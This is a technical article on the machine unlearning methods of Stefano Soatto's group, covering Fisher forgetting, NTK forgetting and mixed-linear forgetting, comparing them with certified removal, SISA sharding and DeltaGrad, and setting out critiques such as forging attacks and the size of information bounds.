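# Stefano Soatto's approach to machine unlearning: its influence and its critics

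## What Soatto's group proposed: forgetting as removing information from the weights

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Between 2019 and 2021, Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto proposed methods for doing this in deep neural networks by altering the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They judged success by how much information about the deleted data an attacker could still extract from the weights or the outputs. Critics have since disputed their definition of forgetting and how well the methods work on networks of practical size.

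Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people request the erasure of their data. Erasing a photograph from a model is harder than erasing it from a database, because training mixes the influence of every photograph into the same weights. The sure way to remove a set of data, called the forget set, is to train a new model from scratch on only the remaining data, called the retain set. This retrained model is the standard for judging any faster method. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the field's goal as emulating that ideal, perfectly or approximately, with less work.

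Retraining a model after every deletion request is rarely practical. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) rules it out as too expensive for networks with hundreds of billions of weights. The paper adds that a retrained model may disrupt other software that depends on it, because even small changes to the training process can alter the model's behaviour.

Soatto is a vice president of applied science at Amazon Web Services and a computer science professor on leave from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to ENGenuity's *Alumnus Profile*. Achille and Golatkar were doctoral students at UCLA. Achille had come from pure mathematics and taken up information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information. He was already applying it to other problems in machine learning before he applied it to unlearning. "For a hammer, everything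 looks like a nail," he joked in Amazon Science's *I don't remember a time in my life when I wasn't interested*.

### Why hiding the data is not enough

Suppose the operator of a system that reads handwritten digits wants it to forget the digit 9. The operator could delete 9 from the list of possible answers, and the system would never answer 9 again. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) use this example to argue that such a system may still contain information about nines and "just suppresses it in the output". Someone who obtained the weights could look for that information in them.

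Soatto's group chose to defend against a "white-box" attacker, who holds the weights, as well as a "black-box" attacker, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, because nobody knew how much of a network's inner state an attacker could reconstruct from its outputs alone. A defender also can't list every attack in advance. A model might pass today's tests and fail one that somebody invents next year, so the group wanted a guarantee that covers every possible test. This is the strongest argument for their approach, and it explains why they measured information instead of, say, the model's accuracy on the deleted images.

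### The definition

Golatkar and colleagues use "readout function" to mean any test that an attacker can run on a model, such as measuring its error on the forget set or its confidence in classifying those images. Their definition of forgetting compares the results of such a test on two models with different training histories.

Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A dataset therefore gives rise to a whole distribution of possible weights. Write D for the full dataset, Dᵣ for the retain set, w for the trained weights and f for the readout function. Someone trains on D and then applies a scrubbing function S, an operation on the weights that is meant to destroy information about the forget set. Someone else trains on Dᵣ alone and applies a reference function S₀, which may not depend on the forget set in any way. Scrubbing succeeds against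 the test f if

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | Dᵣ) ) = 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is expressed in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case, an attacker who sees the test result can do no better than guess whether the model was trained on the forget set.

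The reference function S₀ is needed because scrubbing usually adds noise, so a fair comparison adds noise to the retrained model too. S₀ can't use the forget set. If it could, S could do nothing while S₀ discarded the retrained model and trained a new one on the full dataset. The divergence would be zero, but the scrubbed model would still contain everything it was supposed to forget. The comparison also excludes what anybody could infer without the deleted data. If the dataset consists of faces, an attacker can guess that the deleted images show two eyes, and no scrubbing could or should prevent that.

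Two results turn the definition into a security guarantee. Let Y be any fact about the forget set that an attacker wants to learn. The authors prove that the mutual information between Y and the test result, meaning the amount by which the result reduces uncertainty about Y, is at most the KL divergence above, averaged over possible forget sets. They also prove that running a test can never increase the divergence:

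KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | Dᵣ) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) ).

The right-hand side compares the weights themselves and does not contain f, so a defender who makes it small limits what any readout function can extract, including functions nobody has thought of yet.

Soatto's group describes its condition as a generalised and weaker form of differential privacy. Differentially private training guarantees that changing any single example barely changes the distribution of the weights. This protects everyone in the dataset, but it requires a special training method and is often too hard to achieve in deep learning. Selective forgetting protects only the forget set, and it lets developers train the network in the usual way and adjust its weights afterwards.

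On its own the condition is trivial to meet. Replace every model with the same fixed weights, and no information about the forget set survives, nor does anything else. The authors therefore minimise a sum that they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

(expected loss on the retain set after scrubbing) + λ · KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) ).

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, roughly the size of the model's mistakes. The number λ sets how heavily leaked information is penalized. A high λ gives more forgetting and a less accurate model.

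### From the definition to Fisher forgetting

Nobody can compute that KL term directly for a deep network, because the distribution of possible weights is too complicated. Golatkar and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the random seed, which determines the chance events in training. They compare a model trained on D with one trained on Dᵣ from the same seed, and prove that the average divergence over seeds is an upper bound on the true divergence. If the forget set is small and training is stable, the two sets of weights should be close.

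Suppose that scrubbing consists of a shift h followed by Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and let w′ be the retrained weights. The bound becomes

½ · E[ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ],

which is a squared distance from the retrained weights, measured relative to the noise. It suggests two ways to forget: shift the weights closer to the retrained ones, or add enough noise to cover the remaining gap.

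The shift comes from a simplification. If the loss is quadratic, shaped like a bowl, its slope and curvature at any point reveal where the bottom lies. The Newton step

h(w) = w − B⁻¹∇Lᵣ(w)

goes straight there, where ∇Lᵣ is the slope of the loss on the retain set and B is its matrix of second derivatives. When training has converged on a quadratic loss, this step lands exactly on the retrained weights, and nothing about the forget set remains.

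Real losses are not quadratic, so the step misses its target, and the added noise has to hide the error. For a single weight, let b be the curvature of the retain-set loss, σ² the variance of the error, and s the variance of the noise. The noise raises the expected loss by bs/2 and leaves a leakage term of λσ²/(2s). The best s minimizes the sum of the two and equals √(λσ²/b), so the standard deviation of the noise, √s, is proportional to b^(−1/4).

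Computing B for a deep network is too expensive. The authors replace it with the Fisher information matrix F, computed on the retain set, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. Even F is too large to store, so they keep only its diagonal, one number per weight. That turned out to be too crude for the Newton step but adequate for setting the noise. For deep networks they therefore dropped the step and kept only the noise:

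S(w) = w + (λσ²)^(1/4) · F^(−1/4) · n,

where n is standard Gaussian noise. This is Fisher forgetting.

If a network has two weights with F values of 10,000 and 0.0001, the noise levels given by F^(−1/4) are 0.1 and 10, so the second weight receives noise a hundred times larger. Predictions on the retain set hardly depend on that weight, so they survive, but anything it stored about the forget set is probably lost. The noise was even more uneven in the experiments because, according to an appendix, F^(−1/2) worked better in practice than the F^(−1/4) of the derivation. With that exponent, the two noise levels would be 0.01 and 100.

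Without the Newton step, nothing moves the weights towards those of the retrained model, so the method relies on the two already being close. Soatto's group therefore first trained its networks on a separate dataset, so that training with and without the forget set would start from a common point. As a result, the guarantee does not cover anything in that earlier dataset.

### Forgetting a hundred images

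The main tests used small image datasets. In one, Golatkar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and tried to make it forget 100 images from one class. They compared Fisher forgetting with four simpler methods:

- fine-tuning, which means further training, here on the retain set only;
- negative gradient, which trains the network to do worse on the forget set;
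- random labels, which trains it on wrong answers for the forget set;
- hiding, which removes the class from the final layer.

They also tried their own variant, variational forgetting, which finds the noise levels by optimisation instead of calculating them from F. The figures are average error rates over three runs.

| Model | Test images | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
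| Retrained (the target) | 14.6% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Negative gradient | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random labels | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hiding | 21.0% | 100.0% | 9.9% |
| Fisher forgetting | 19.8% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Variational forgetting | 20.9% | 6.3% | 8.8% |

A network trained without the forget set still classifies most of those photographs correctly, because it has learned from similar ones. Its error on them is 19.3%, which is the target for forgetting. Hiding the class raises the error far above that, and fine-tuning leaves it at zero. Fisher forgetting comes close, at 23.3%, but it also raises error by about five percentage points on test images and eight on the retain set, where the retrained model makes no errors.

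This is also the best of the comparable results for Fisher forgetting. Soatto's group ran the 100-image test on two datasets with two kinds of network, and Fisher forgetting fell further short of the target in the other three combinations. On a set of celebrity faces called Lacuna-10, for instance, the same small network reached a forget-set error of 8.0% against a target of 15.3%.

Judged by error rates alone, negative gradient, a cruder method, did better than Fisher forgetting when the task was to forget an entire class. On CIFAR-10, it matched the retrained model's 100% error on the deleted class, made no errors on the retain set, and came within a percentage point of the retrained model's error on test images. Fisher forgetting did worse on the retain set and the test images. Soatto's group argued that error rates measure only a network's outputs and can miss information still in its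 weights, so they added two more readout functions.

One measure is relearn time, the number of passes over the full dataset (epochs) a scrubbed model needs in further training before its loss on the forget set falls below a threshold. If it needs only a few, the weights probably still held the information. Networks treated with the simpler methods all relearned quickly. Those scrubbed with noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needs.

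The other test compares the spread of the model's output confidence on the forget set with that of the retrained model, since networks tend to be more confident about images from their training data. After training on random labels, the network's outputs on the deleted images clustered around chance. A model trained without those images would not be so uniformly unsure, so an attacker could use the unusual uncertainty to identify them. Soatto's group calls this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous. On this test, the noise-based methods looked more like the retrained model.

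Their method, unlike the simpler ones, also gave an upper bound on the information left behind, but in the CIFAR-10 test above that bound was tens of thousands of nats.

### Moving the weights first

Fisher forgetting's weakness is its reliance on noise. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) found that the original and retrained weights could be far apart. Noise large enough to cover that distance also destroyed information about the retain set. They returned to shifting the weights before adding noise, but computed the shift in a new way.

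The Newton step has a basic problem in deep learning. A network usually has more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. The loss is flat along those directions, the matrix B has no inverse, and the curvature does not reveal where retraining would end up. The authors instead approximated the network as a linear function of its weights around their pre-trained values. The mathematics of this approximation rests on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that records how far a training step on one image changes the output on another. For a linear model with a squared-error loss, a formula gives the end point of training. Computing it once for the full dataset and once for the retain set, and taking the difference, yields the shift:

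h(w) = w + P ∇f₀(D_f)ᵀ M V.

∇f₀(D_f) contains the gradients of the network's outputs on the forget set D_f, which are the directions in which training on those images moves the weights. P removes the components that overlap with the gradients of the retain set, so that within the linear approximation the shift does not change outputs on retained images. M and V determine how far to move in each remaining direction. Noise then covers the approximation error, as before. This method is called NTK forgetting. In practice, the linear approximation gave roughly the right direction but too short a shift, so Soatto's group rescaled the shift with a geometric correction.

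The 2020 paper also considered black-box attackers, who can send queries but can't see the weights. The 2019 bound assumes full access to the weights, so it overstates the danger from such attackers. Two networks can have very different weights and nearly identical outputs, and someone who sees only the outputs can't exploit the difference in weights as easily. Golatkar and colleagues bounded the information available from a given number of queries. This bound depends on how far the outputs differ from those of the retrained model, and it grows with the number of queries instead of the number of weights. In their experiments, it was orders of magnitude smaller than the white-box bound at the same accuracy. They warn that the choice of query matters, however, because images from the forget set revealed more than other images did.

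The experiments were small because the method required too much memory for much larger ones. Each main dataset had 500 training images, 100 from each of five classes, and the task was to forget 25 of them. At that scale, NTK forgetting's error rates, relearn time and resistance to membership inference (an attack that guesses whether given data was used in training) were all within or near the range of retrained models. Fisher forgetting could forget as much only with high error on the retain set and test images.

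### Building a network that can forget

In the group's third paper, *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2021, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained a network that was easy to scrub from the start, instead of approximating an ordinary network after training. In a talk, *Selective Forgetting and Mixed Privacy in Deep Networks*, Golatkar presents the change as a consequence of the NTK paper, reasoning that if a linear approximation makes forgetting tractable, one can train the linear model itself.

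The method, Mixed-Linear Forgetting, divides the data in two. Core data, such as a large public image collection, will never need deleting. User data might. The developers first train an ordinary network f on the core data and freeze its weights. They then train a second set of weights, u, on the user data, and these enter the model only linearly:

output(x) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · u.

All the information from user data is in u. With a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights, finding u is a quadratic problem with a single solution. The Newton step, which failed on deep networks in 2019, therefore gives the right answer in theory. The matrix of second derivatives is still too big to store, so Soatto's group finds the step by a short optimisation that never builds the matrix, then adds a little noise to mask the remaining error. To forget all user data at once, they set u to zero.

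They tested this on ResNet-50, an image network, pre-trained on ImageNet, and linearised only its final layers. On several image-classification datasets, the linearised model was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. They then deleted 10% of the training data in ten successive requests. Each request took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, a speed-up of 16 to 25 times. The scrubbed model was close to the retrained one on error rates, relearn time and membership inference, while Fisher forgetting was not.

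These results are much better than those of 2019, on a larger network and without the heavy loss of accuracy. But they require developers to train on the user data in this special linear form, whereas the 2019 method worked on networks trained in the usual way. As in 2019, the guarantee does not cover the data used for pre-training, so somebody has to decide beforehand which data will never need deleting. Golatkar and colleagues say that efficiently removing information from an ordinary, non-linear deep network "still remains an unsolved problem at large". Achille and colleagues took the same view in 2023, writing that common ways of estimating the influence of training examples fail on large deep networks, and that a "safe core" of data that will never need removal makes the task easier.

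## The rival approaches: certified removal, sharded training and gradient methods

Two rival proposals appeared within about a month of *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. Researchers at Cornell University and Facebook offered a proof of removal, though only for simple models. A group at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Wisconsin–Madison reorganised training so that deleting data requires retraining only a small part of the system. Others tried to reverse training by running its steps backwards or correcting a stored record of them.

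### Certified removal

Soatto's group measured the average difference between a scrubbed model and a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, put a limit on the worst case. Let A be the training algorithm, M the removal method, x the deleted example and T any set of possible models. M performs ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every x and every T,

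e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

The numerator is the chance that training on everything and then removing x produces a model in T, and the denominator is the chance that training without x does. If ε is 0.1, neither chance can exceed the other by more than about 11%. A looser version allows the bound to fail with a small probability δ.

A limit on this ratio is stronger than a limit on KL divergence. KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm, so if the ratio never exceeds e^ε, the divergence can't exceed ε. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio. Suppose one outcome occurs 1% of the time after removal but only 0.001% of the time after retraining. The KL divergence can be as low as 0.06 nats, which looks like near-perfect forgetting. Yet an attacker who sees that outcome knows it is 1,000 times likelier under removal than under retraining,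 and ε must be at least about 6.9 to cover that ratio.

Guo's guarantee with ε = 1 implies a divergence of at most 1 nat, whereas the Soatto group's bound for Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10 was in the tens of thousands. Guo's guarantee holds in advance, for any dataset. Golatkar and colleagues in Soatto's group argued in 2020 that bounds of that kind "would be impossible or vacuous" for deep networks, so they accepted large bounds calculated afterwards for a particular network.

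Guo's method uses the same Newton step as the 2019 Soatto paper. Let w* be the weights trained on all the data, Δ the gradient of the loss on the deleted example, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the retain-set loss. The new weights are

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Soatto's group wrote the step using the slope of the retain-set loss instead. Once training has converged, the slopes on the deleted data and on the remaining data cancel, so the two formulas agree. For least-squares regression the step is exact, which gives ε = 0 without any noise. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, it leaves an error, and Guo and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as the training set grows.

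Even a tiny error in removal can reveal that a model was trained on the deleted example. Guo and colleagues imagine a linear model in which each training example has a feature of its own, whose weight stays at zero unless that example was in the training data. If a removal method leaves the weight very close to zero but not exactly zero, anyone who sees the weight knows that the example was there.

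Guo's group hides such traces by adding a random term bᵀw to the loss before training. The term changes the slope of the loss by an amount the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker can't tell whether a leftover slope comes from the deleted example or from the added term. Soatto's group adds its noise after a deletion request, whereas Guo's method requires developers to plan for deletions before they train. Errors also accumulate with each removal, and the model needs retraining when their total exceeds what the noise can mask.

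The method works well within these limits. In a test on a million photographs of scenes, a linear classifier that could support more than 10,000 removals was 83.3% accurate, against 88.6% for one that supported none. Removal took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for retraining. But the classifier used features from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, and the method did not remove any data from that network.

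The proof requires a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that retraining has a definite endpoint. A deep network's loss has many low points, so retraining without one example may end at a different one, and Guo's proof doesn't bound how far away that is. Guo's paper lists non-convex models as unsupported. For deep networks, it applies the method only to a final linear layer, and the layers beneath must come from public data or from differentially private training. In the private case, the two ε values add up. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, against 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

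Golatkar and colleagues objected that Guo's group provides no way to remove information from the deep network itself. That is true, but Soatto's group accepted a similar compromise in its third paper, which removes information only from a linear part and not from the frozen network.

Later researchers have tried to relax Guo's conditions. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 conference paper, addresses deep networks directly. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) covers cases where the developer no longer has the original training data, which is needed to compute Guo's H. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) uses Guo's random term in deep models. Its stated aim is to approximate a retrained model's predictions well, which is a weaker goal than bounding everything an attacker could learn.

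### Sharded training

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) wanted a deleted example to have no influence at all, and they rejected guarantees that hold only up to some ε. They saw retraining as the only convincing way to remove that influence. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), reduces the computation that retraining takes.

The developer splits the data into separate shards and trains a model on each one independently. The system's answer is the models' majority vote. A deleted example can have influenced only one model, so only that model needs retraining.

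Slicing saves more time within a shard. The developer trains the model on the first slice of the shard's data, saves a copy of the weights, then trains on the first two slices together, and so on. To delete an example in slice 30, the developer reloads the copy saved after slice 29 and continues training without the example.

For a single request, splitting the data into S shards cuts retraining by a factor of S, and slicing speeds it up by at most another 1.5 times on average. The advantage fades as requests accumulate, because they land in different shards. If K requests arrive together, the share of the data that needs retraining is roughly

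1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

With 20 shards, 60 requests bring that share to 95%. This fits the authors' finding that SISA stops saving time once requests outnumber shards by about three to one. They argue that real services will rarely reach that point, because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggests about one request per million data points.

The main tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each:

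| Task | Requests | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top five guesses) |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each shard holds few examples of any one class and the model trained on it is weak. Starting from a pre-trained network helps a lot. When Bourtoule and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet and then used ten shards for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell by about four percentage points for the top guess and less than one for the top five. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the pre-training data, a limitation that also applies to Soatto's methods.

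Sharded training also requires extra storage, since 20 shards of 50 slices each produce 1,000 saved sets of weights. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that disk space is much cheaper than processor time and that developers routinely save copies during training anyway.

SISA therefore offers a deep-learning system in which deleted data provably has no influence, which Soatto's group could not offer. The result is equivalent to a SISA system retrained on the remaining data, not to a single network trained on all of that data, which may be more accurate. Unlike Fisher forgetting, SISA can't be applied to a network that already exists, because developers must adopt it before training.

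Soatto's group has been inconsistent about sharding. In a revised version of its 2019 paper, the group discusses sharding along with two other methods and concludes that "none of these methods can be applied for deep networks". That is wrong about SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues tested on ResNet-50, a deep network that Soatto's group also used in its third paper. In 2020 Golatkar and colleagues objected only to the storage sharding requires and to having to retrain some of the models. The group accepted in its third paper that sharding "allows perfect forgetting", and later took up the method itself.

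*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) extends SISA to deleting whole classes from image networks. The original design handles this case poorly because random sharding spreads every class across all the shards, so deleting a class would mean retraining every model.

### Gradient methods

Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against its gradient. Gradient ascent, the "negative gradient" baseline of the 2019 tests, does the opposite on the forget set:

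w ← w + η∇L_f(w),

where L_f is the loss on the forget set and η the size of the step. It is quick and simple, and it doesn't need the retain set. It also resembles certified removal, since Guo's Newton step takes the same gradient and rescales it by the curvature of the loss. The rescaling matters because it tells the Newton step how far to go. Plain ascent has no natural stopping point. The usual loss for classification can grow without limit, whereas a retrained model still gets most of the deleted images right.

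Random relabelling, another of those baselines, continues training on the whole dataset, so that the randomly labelled images pull the weights in arbitrary directions.

*DeltaGrad* (2020) is more careful. It tries to work out the path that training would have taken without the deleted data. During the original training, the developer stores the weights and the gradient at every step. If m of the n examples are then deleted, each step should have been

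w_(t+1) = w_t − (η / (n − m)) · [n∇L(w_t; D) − m∇L(w_t; D_f)].

Computing the gradient on the forget set D_f takes little compute because that set is small. The gradient on the full dataset D takes much more, and the stored one is no longer exact because the corrected path has moved away from the original. DeltaGrad estimates the full gradient from the stored values and how the gradient changed over recent steps. To stop errors from building up, it calculates the gradient exactly for an initial period and at regular intervals afterwards.

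The method works for any model trained by ordinary gradient steps and requires no added noise. Its weakness for deep learning is the size of the record it needs, which would contain 500 billion numbers for a network of 25 million weights trained for 10,000 steps. Without noise, nothing hides the remaining errors from an attacker who looks for them.

Some gradient methods do come with proofs, including Descent-to-Delete, which continues training on the remaining data with noisy gradient descent. On a strongly convex loss, this leads to the same minimum wherever it starts, so the influence of the deleted data fades. Golatkar and colleagues borrowed some of its proof techniques for their third paper, but judged the method impractical for large deep networks.

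### The one direct comparison

In *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021) compared the 2019 Soatto method ("Fisher"), Guo's method ("Influence") and DeltaGrad. They used logistic regression on six datasets, ranging from 12,000 handwritten digits to 9.9 million simulated particle collisions. Deleting even half the data at random hardly affected accuracy, so they made the task harder by deleting unusual examples from a single class until a retrained model lost 1%, 5% or 10% of its accuracy.

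They measured accuracy on test data, speed relative to retraining, and what they called certifiability, meaning how closely the unlearned model's accuracy on the deleted data matched that of a retrained model. Despite its name, this last measure involves no proof. It is a single readout function, and a useless model can score well on it, because enough noise makes both the unlearned and retrained models guess at random, so their accuracies match.

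Fisher had the best certifiability overall, Guo's method was the fastest, and DeltaGrad was steady but weaker on all three measures. With moderate noise, Fisher gave the best balance between test accuracy and certifiability. Its accuracy on the deleted data was within 3% of the retrained model's on five datasets but differed by 15% on the sixth.

Speed depended on the number of features, because both Newton methods must invert a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. Without noise, they ran up to about 200 and 50 times faster than retraining on the two datasets with the fewest features (28 and 54), but only about 5 and 1.8 times faster on the two with the most (2,000 and 3,072). DeltaGrad was slower than retraining on the first pair and 2.5 to 2.9 times faster on the second.

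Adding noise put Fisher at a disadvantage, because it shapes the noise with another costly matrix calculation at every deletion, while Guo's method adds noise only during training. These were the best speed-ups with noise:

| Features per example | Guo's method | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (two datasets) | 168× and 29× | 9× and 8.5× |
| 2,000 to 3,072 (two datasets) | 20× and 2.5× | 0.4× and 1.3× |

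A speed-up of 0.4 means unlearning took 2.5 times as long as retraining. These models have 3,072 features or fewer, so they are tiny compared with a deep network.

The Fisher method in this comparison also differs from the Fisher forgetting that Soatto's group used on deep networks. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis include the Newton step and use the full Fisher matrix, which for logistic regression equals the true matrix of second derivatives. The deep-network version does neither. The good results therefore support the 2019 paper's theory under conditions close to its assumptions, but they are not evidence that noise alone works on a deep network.

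### How surveys classify the work

Surveys usually divide unlearning into exact methods, which give the same result as retraining, and approximate ones. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, count SISA as exact, and Fisher, Guo's method, DeltaGrad and Descent-to-Delete as approximate. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023) builds its account of exact unlearning around SISA, and warns that isolated training can make a model generalise less well. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that SISA suits simple tasks, but on complex ones it needs help from methods such as transfer learning.

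Accounts of Soatto's work disagree about which data it uses to update the model. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis say that it uses the remaining data and that Guo's method uses the deleted data. Mercuri and colleagues say the reverse. Both accounts have some basis. Guo's formula takes its gradient from the deleted data and its curvature from the remaining data. The 2019 Soatto paper writes the Newton step in terms of the remaining data, but also shows how to compute it from the deleted data alone if the developer has stored the curvature of the original loss. The paper's Fisher forgetting method calculates its noise from the remaining data, so Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe it more accurately.

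Reviewers also disagree about which models the work applies to. Mercuri and colleagues write that the 2020 paper extended the method to deep networks, but the 2019 paper had already tested it on them. Bourtoule and colleagues list the 2019 paper beside Guo's as a "certified removal mechanism". They then describe only Guo's Newton step and conclude that such a mechanism suits simple models such as linear regression. Part of the confusion comes from the 2019 paper, which contains both the noisy Newton step and the noise-only version.

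## Does the definition capture forgetting?

Nearly all the methods compared so far aim to match a retrained model. Critics have attacked both that aim and how Soatto's group measures how closely a scrubbed model matches the retrained one. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, sort existing definitions by how they compare the two models. Exact definitions require identical distributions, while approximate ones limit either a divergence or a ratio of probabilities. The Soatto group's definition, which limits a divergence, and Guo's, which limits a ratio, are both approximate, so several of the objections below apply to both.

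### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that closeness to a retrained model does not prove that a model has forgotten data, because training can reach the same weights with or without the forget set. They compare a trained network to a Lego castle built from blocks borrowed from two friends. If one friend wants a block back, the builder can return an identical unused block from the other friend and leave the castle unchanged. Similarly, a developer could claim to have unlearned a photograph without changing any weights. They cite the 2019 and 2020 papers from Soatto's group as work that defines unlearning "in the parameter space", meaning by the weights.

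Their technique is called forging. At each training step, the program averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. Forging relies on the fact that many different batches have nearly the same average gradient. To fake the deletion of a photograph, a developer who has logged every batch and the weights after every step looks for a substitute for each batch that contained the photograph. The substitute must leave out the photograph but move the weights almost identically. The edited log then records a training run that ends at the same weights and never uses the photograph.

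Large batches make forging easier. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single example and b is the batch size, the chance that a random batch's update lies more than ε from the average is at most

σ² / (bε²).

As the batch size b grows, every batch gives nearly the average update, so one batch can replace another. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images that excluded the chosen image, kept the best match, and produced weights within about 10⁻⁶ of the logged ones.

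But the Soatto group's definition compares how often training produces given weights with and without the forget set, not just whether it could produce them without it. Suppose training with a photograph produces certain weights nine times in ten, and training without it produces them one time in ten. Anyone who sees those weights has good reason to think that the developer used the photograph, even though training without it could also have produced them. The divergence is about 1.8 nats, so the definition would count this as a failure to forget.

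Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply, pointing out that a forger could also change how often the training program picks each batch, so that the whole distribution of weights without the photograph matches the distribution with it. However, the forger would have to set those frequencies by consulting training runs that used the photograph. Such a sampling rule breaks the conditions set by Soatto's group, which compares the same training algorithm on two datasets and doesn't let the reference function depend on the forget set.

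The two groups also assume different adversaries. Soatto's group assumes an honest developer and an outsider who tries to extract deleted data. In Thudi's scenario, the adversary is a developer who wants to convince a regulator that deletion took place when it didn't. The objection holds in that scenario, because a regulator can't tell from the final weights what the developer did. It also applies to full retraining, because a developer can forge the log of a retraining run. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a regulator must check the process itself, even for certified methods such as Guo's. The objection doesn't show that an honestly scrubbed model leaks anything, and Thudi and colleagues even suggest that easy forging may be a sign that training reveals little about individual examples.

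### Whether forging works in practice

Later work suggests that a careful regulator could catch a forger. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) considered a verifier who recomputes steps from the log and compares the results with the recorded weights. Even an honest log won't match exactly, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. To pass the check, a forger therefore has to keep the mismatch as small as these rounding differences.

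A photograph normally appears once in every pass over the data, so the forger needs a good match every time. Existing attacks don't reliably produce one. Replacing a whole batch produced a mismatch at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times at a third, coarser one. Replacing one image in a large batch worked better, but the mismatch ranged from close to the honest error to nearly 100,000 times larger, depending on the image and the stage of training.

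The verifier also has to know how much error to allow. Suliman and colleagues found honest errors of about 10⁻⁸ when they recomputed a digit-reading network's log on the same chip, but up to 10⁻⁶ on a different one. With a strict limit, the verifier could reject an honest developer who used other hardware, but loosening the limit makes forgery easier.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that, under mild conditions, the volume of data points whose gradient falls within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as

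ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in each data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression r is 2, so with digit images of 784 pixels the exponent would be 391. Points that match closely are therefore extremely rare, and Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would have to use odd-looking data that a statistical test could spot. Thudi's attack avoids odd-looking data by choosing from real training images, but then it has to accept the larger errors that Suliman's verifier looks for.

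Neither result rules out a better attack. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes up Thudi's suggestion of verifying the process. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly that don't reveal its inputs, and includes defences against two known forging attacks.

### How much is 33,400 nats?

A second objection concerns the size of the Soatto group's bounds. Golatkar and colleagues report that at most 33,400 nats of information about the 100 CIFAR-10 images in the 2019 test remained after Fisher forgetting, give or take 16,700 across three runs. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, gives a sense of scale.

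Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three eight-bit colour values, which makes 24,576 bits per image. A hundred images contain about 2.46 million bits, or 1.7 million nats.

| Quantity, for 100 CIFAR-10 images | Nats |
|---|---|
| Raw pixel data | 1,703,000 |
| Upper bound after Fisher forgetting | 33,400 |
| Upper bound after variational forgetting | 21,600 |
| A separate yes-or-no answer for each image: was it used? | 69 |
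| One yes-or-no answer for the whole set: was it used? | 0.69 |

The Fisher bound is about 2% of the raw data, but a larger share of the information in the images, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. An attacker can violate someone's privacy without reconstructing the images. Learning whether the developer used the set at all takes at most 0.69 nats, and the bound is almost 50,000 times that.

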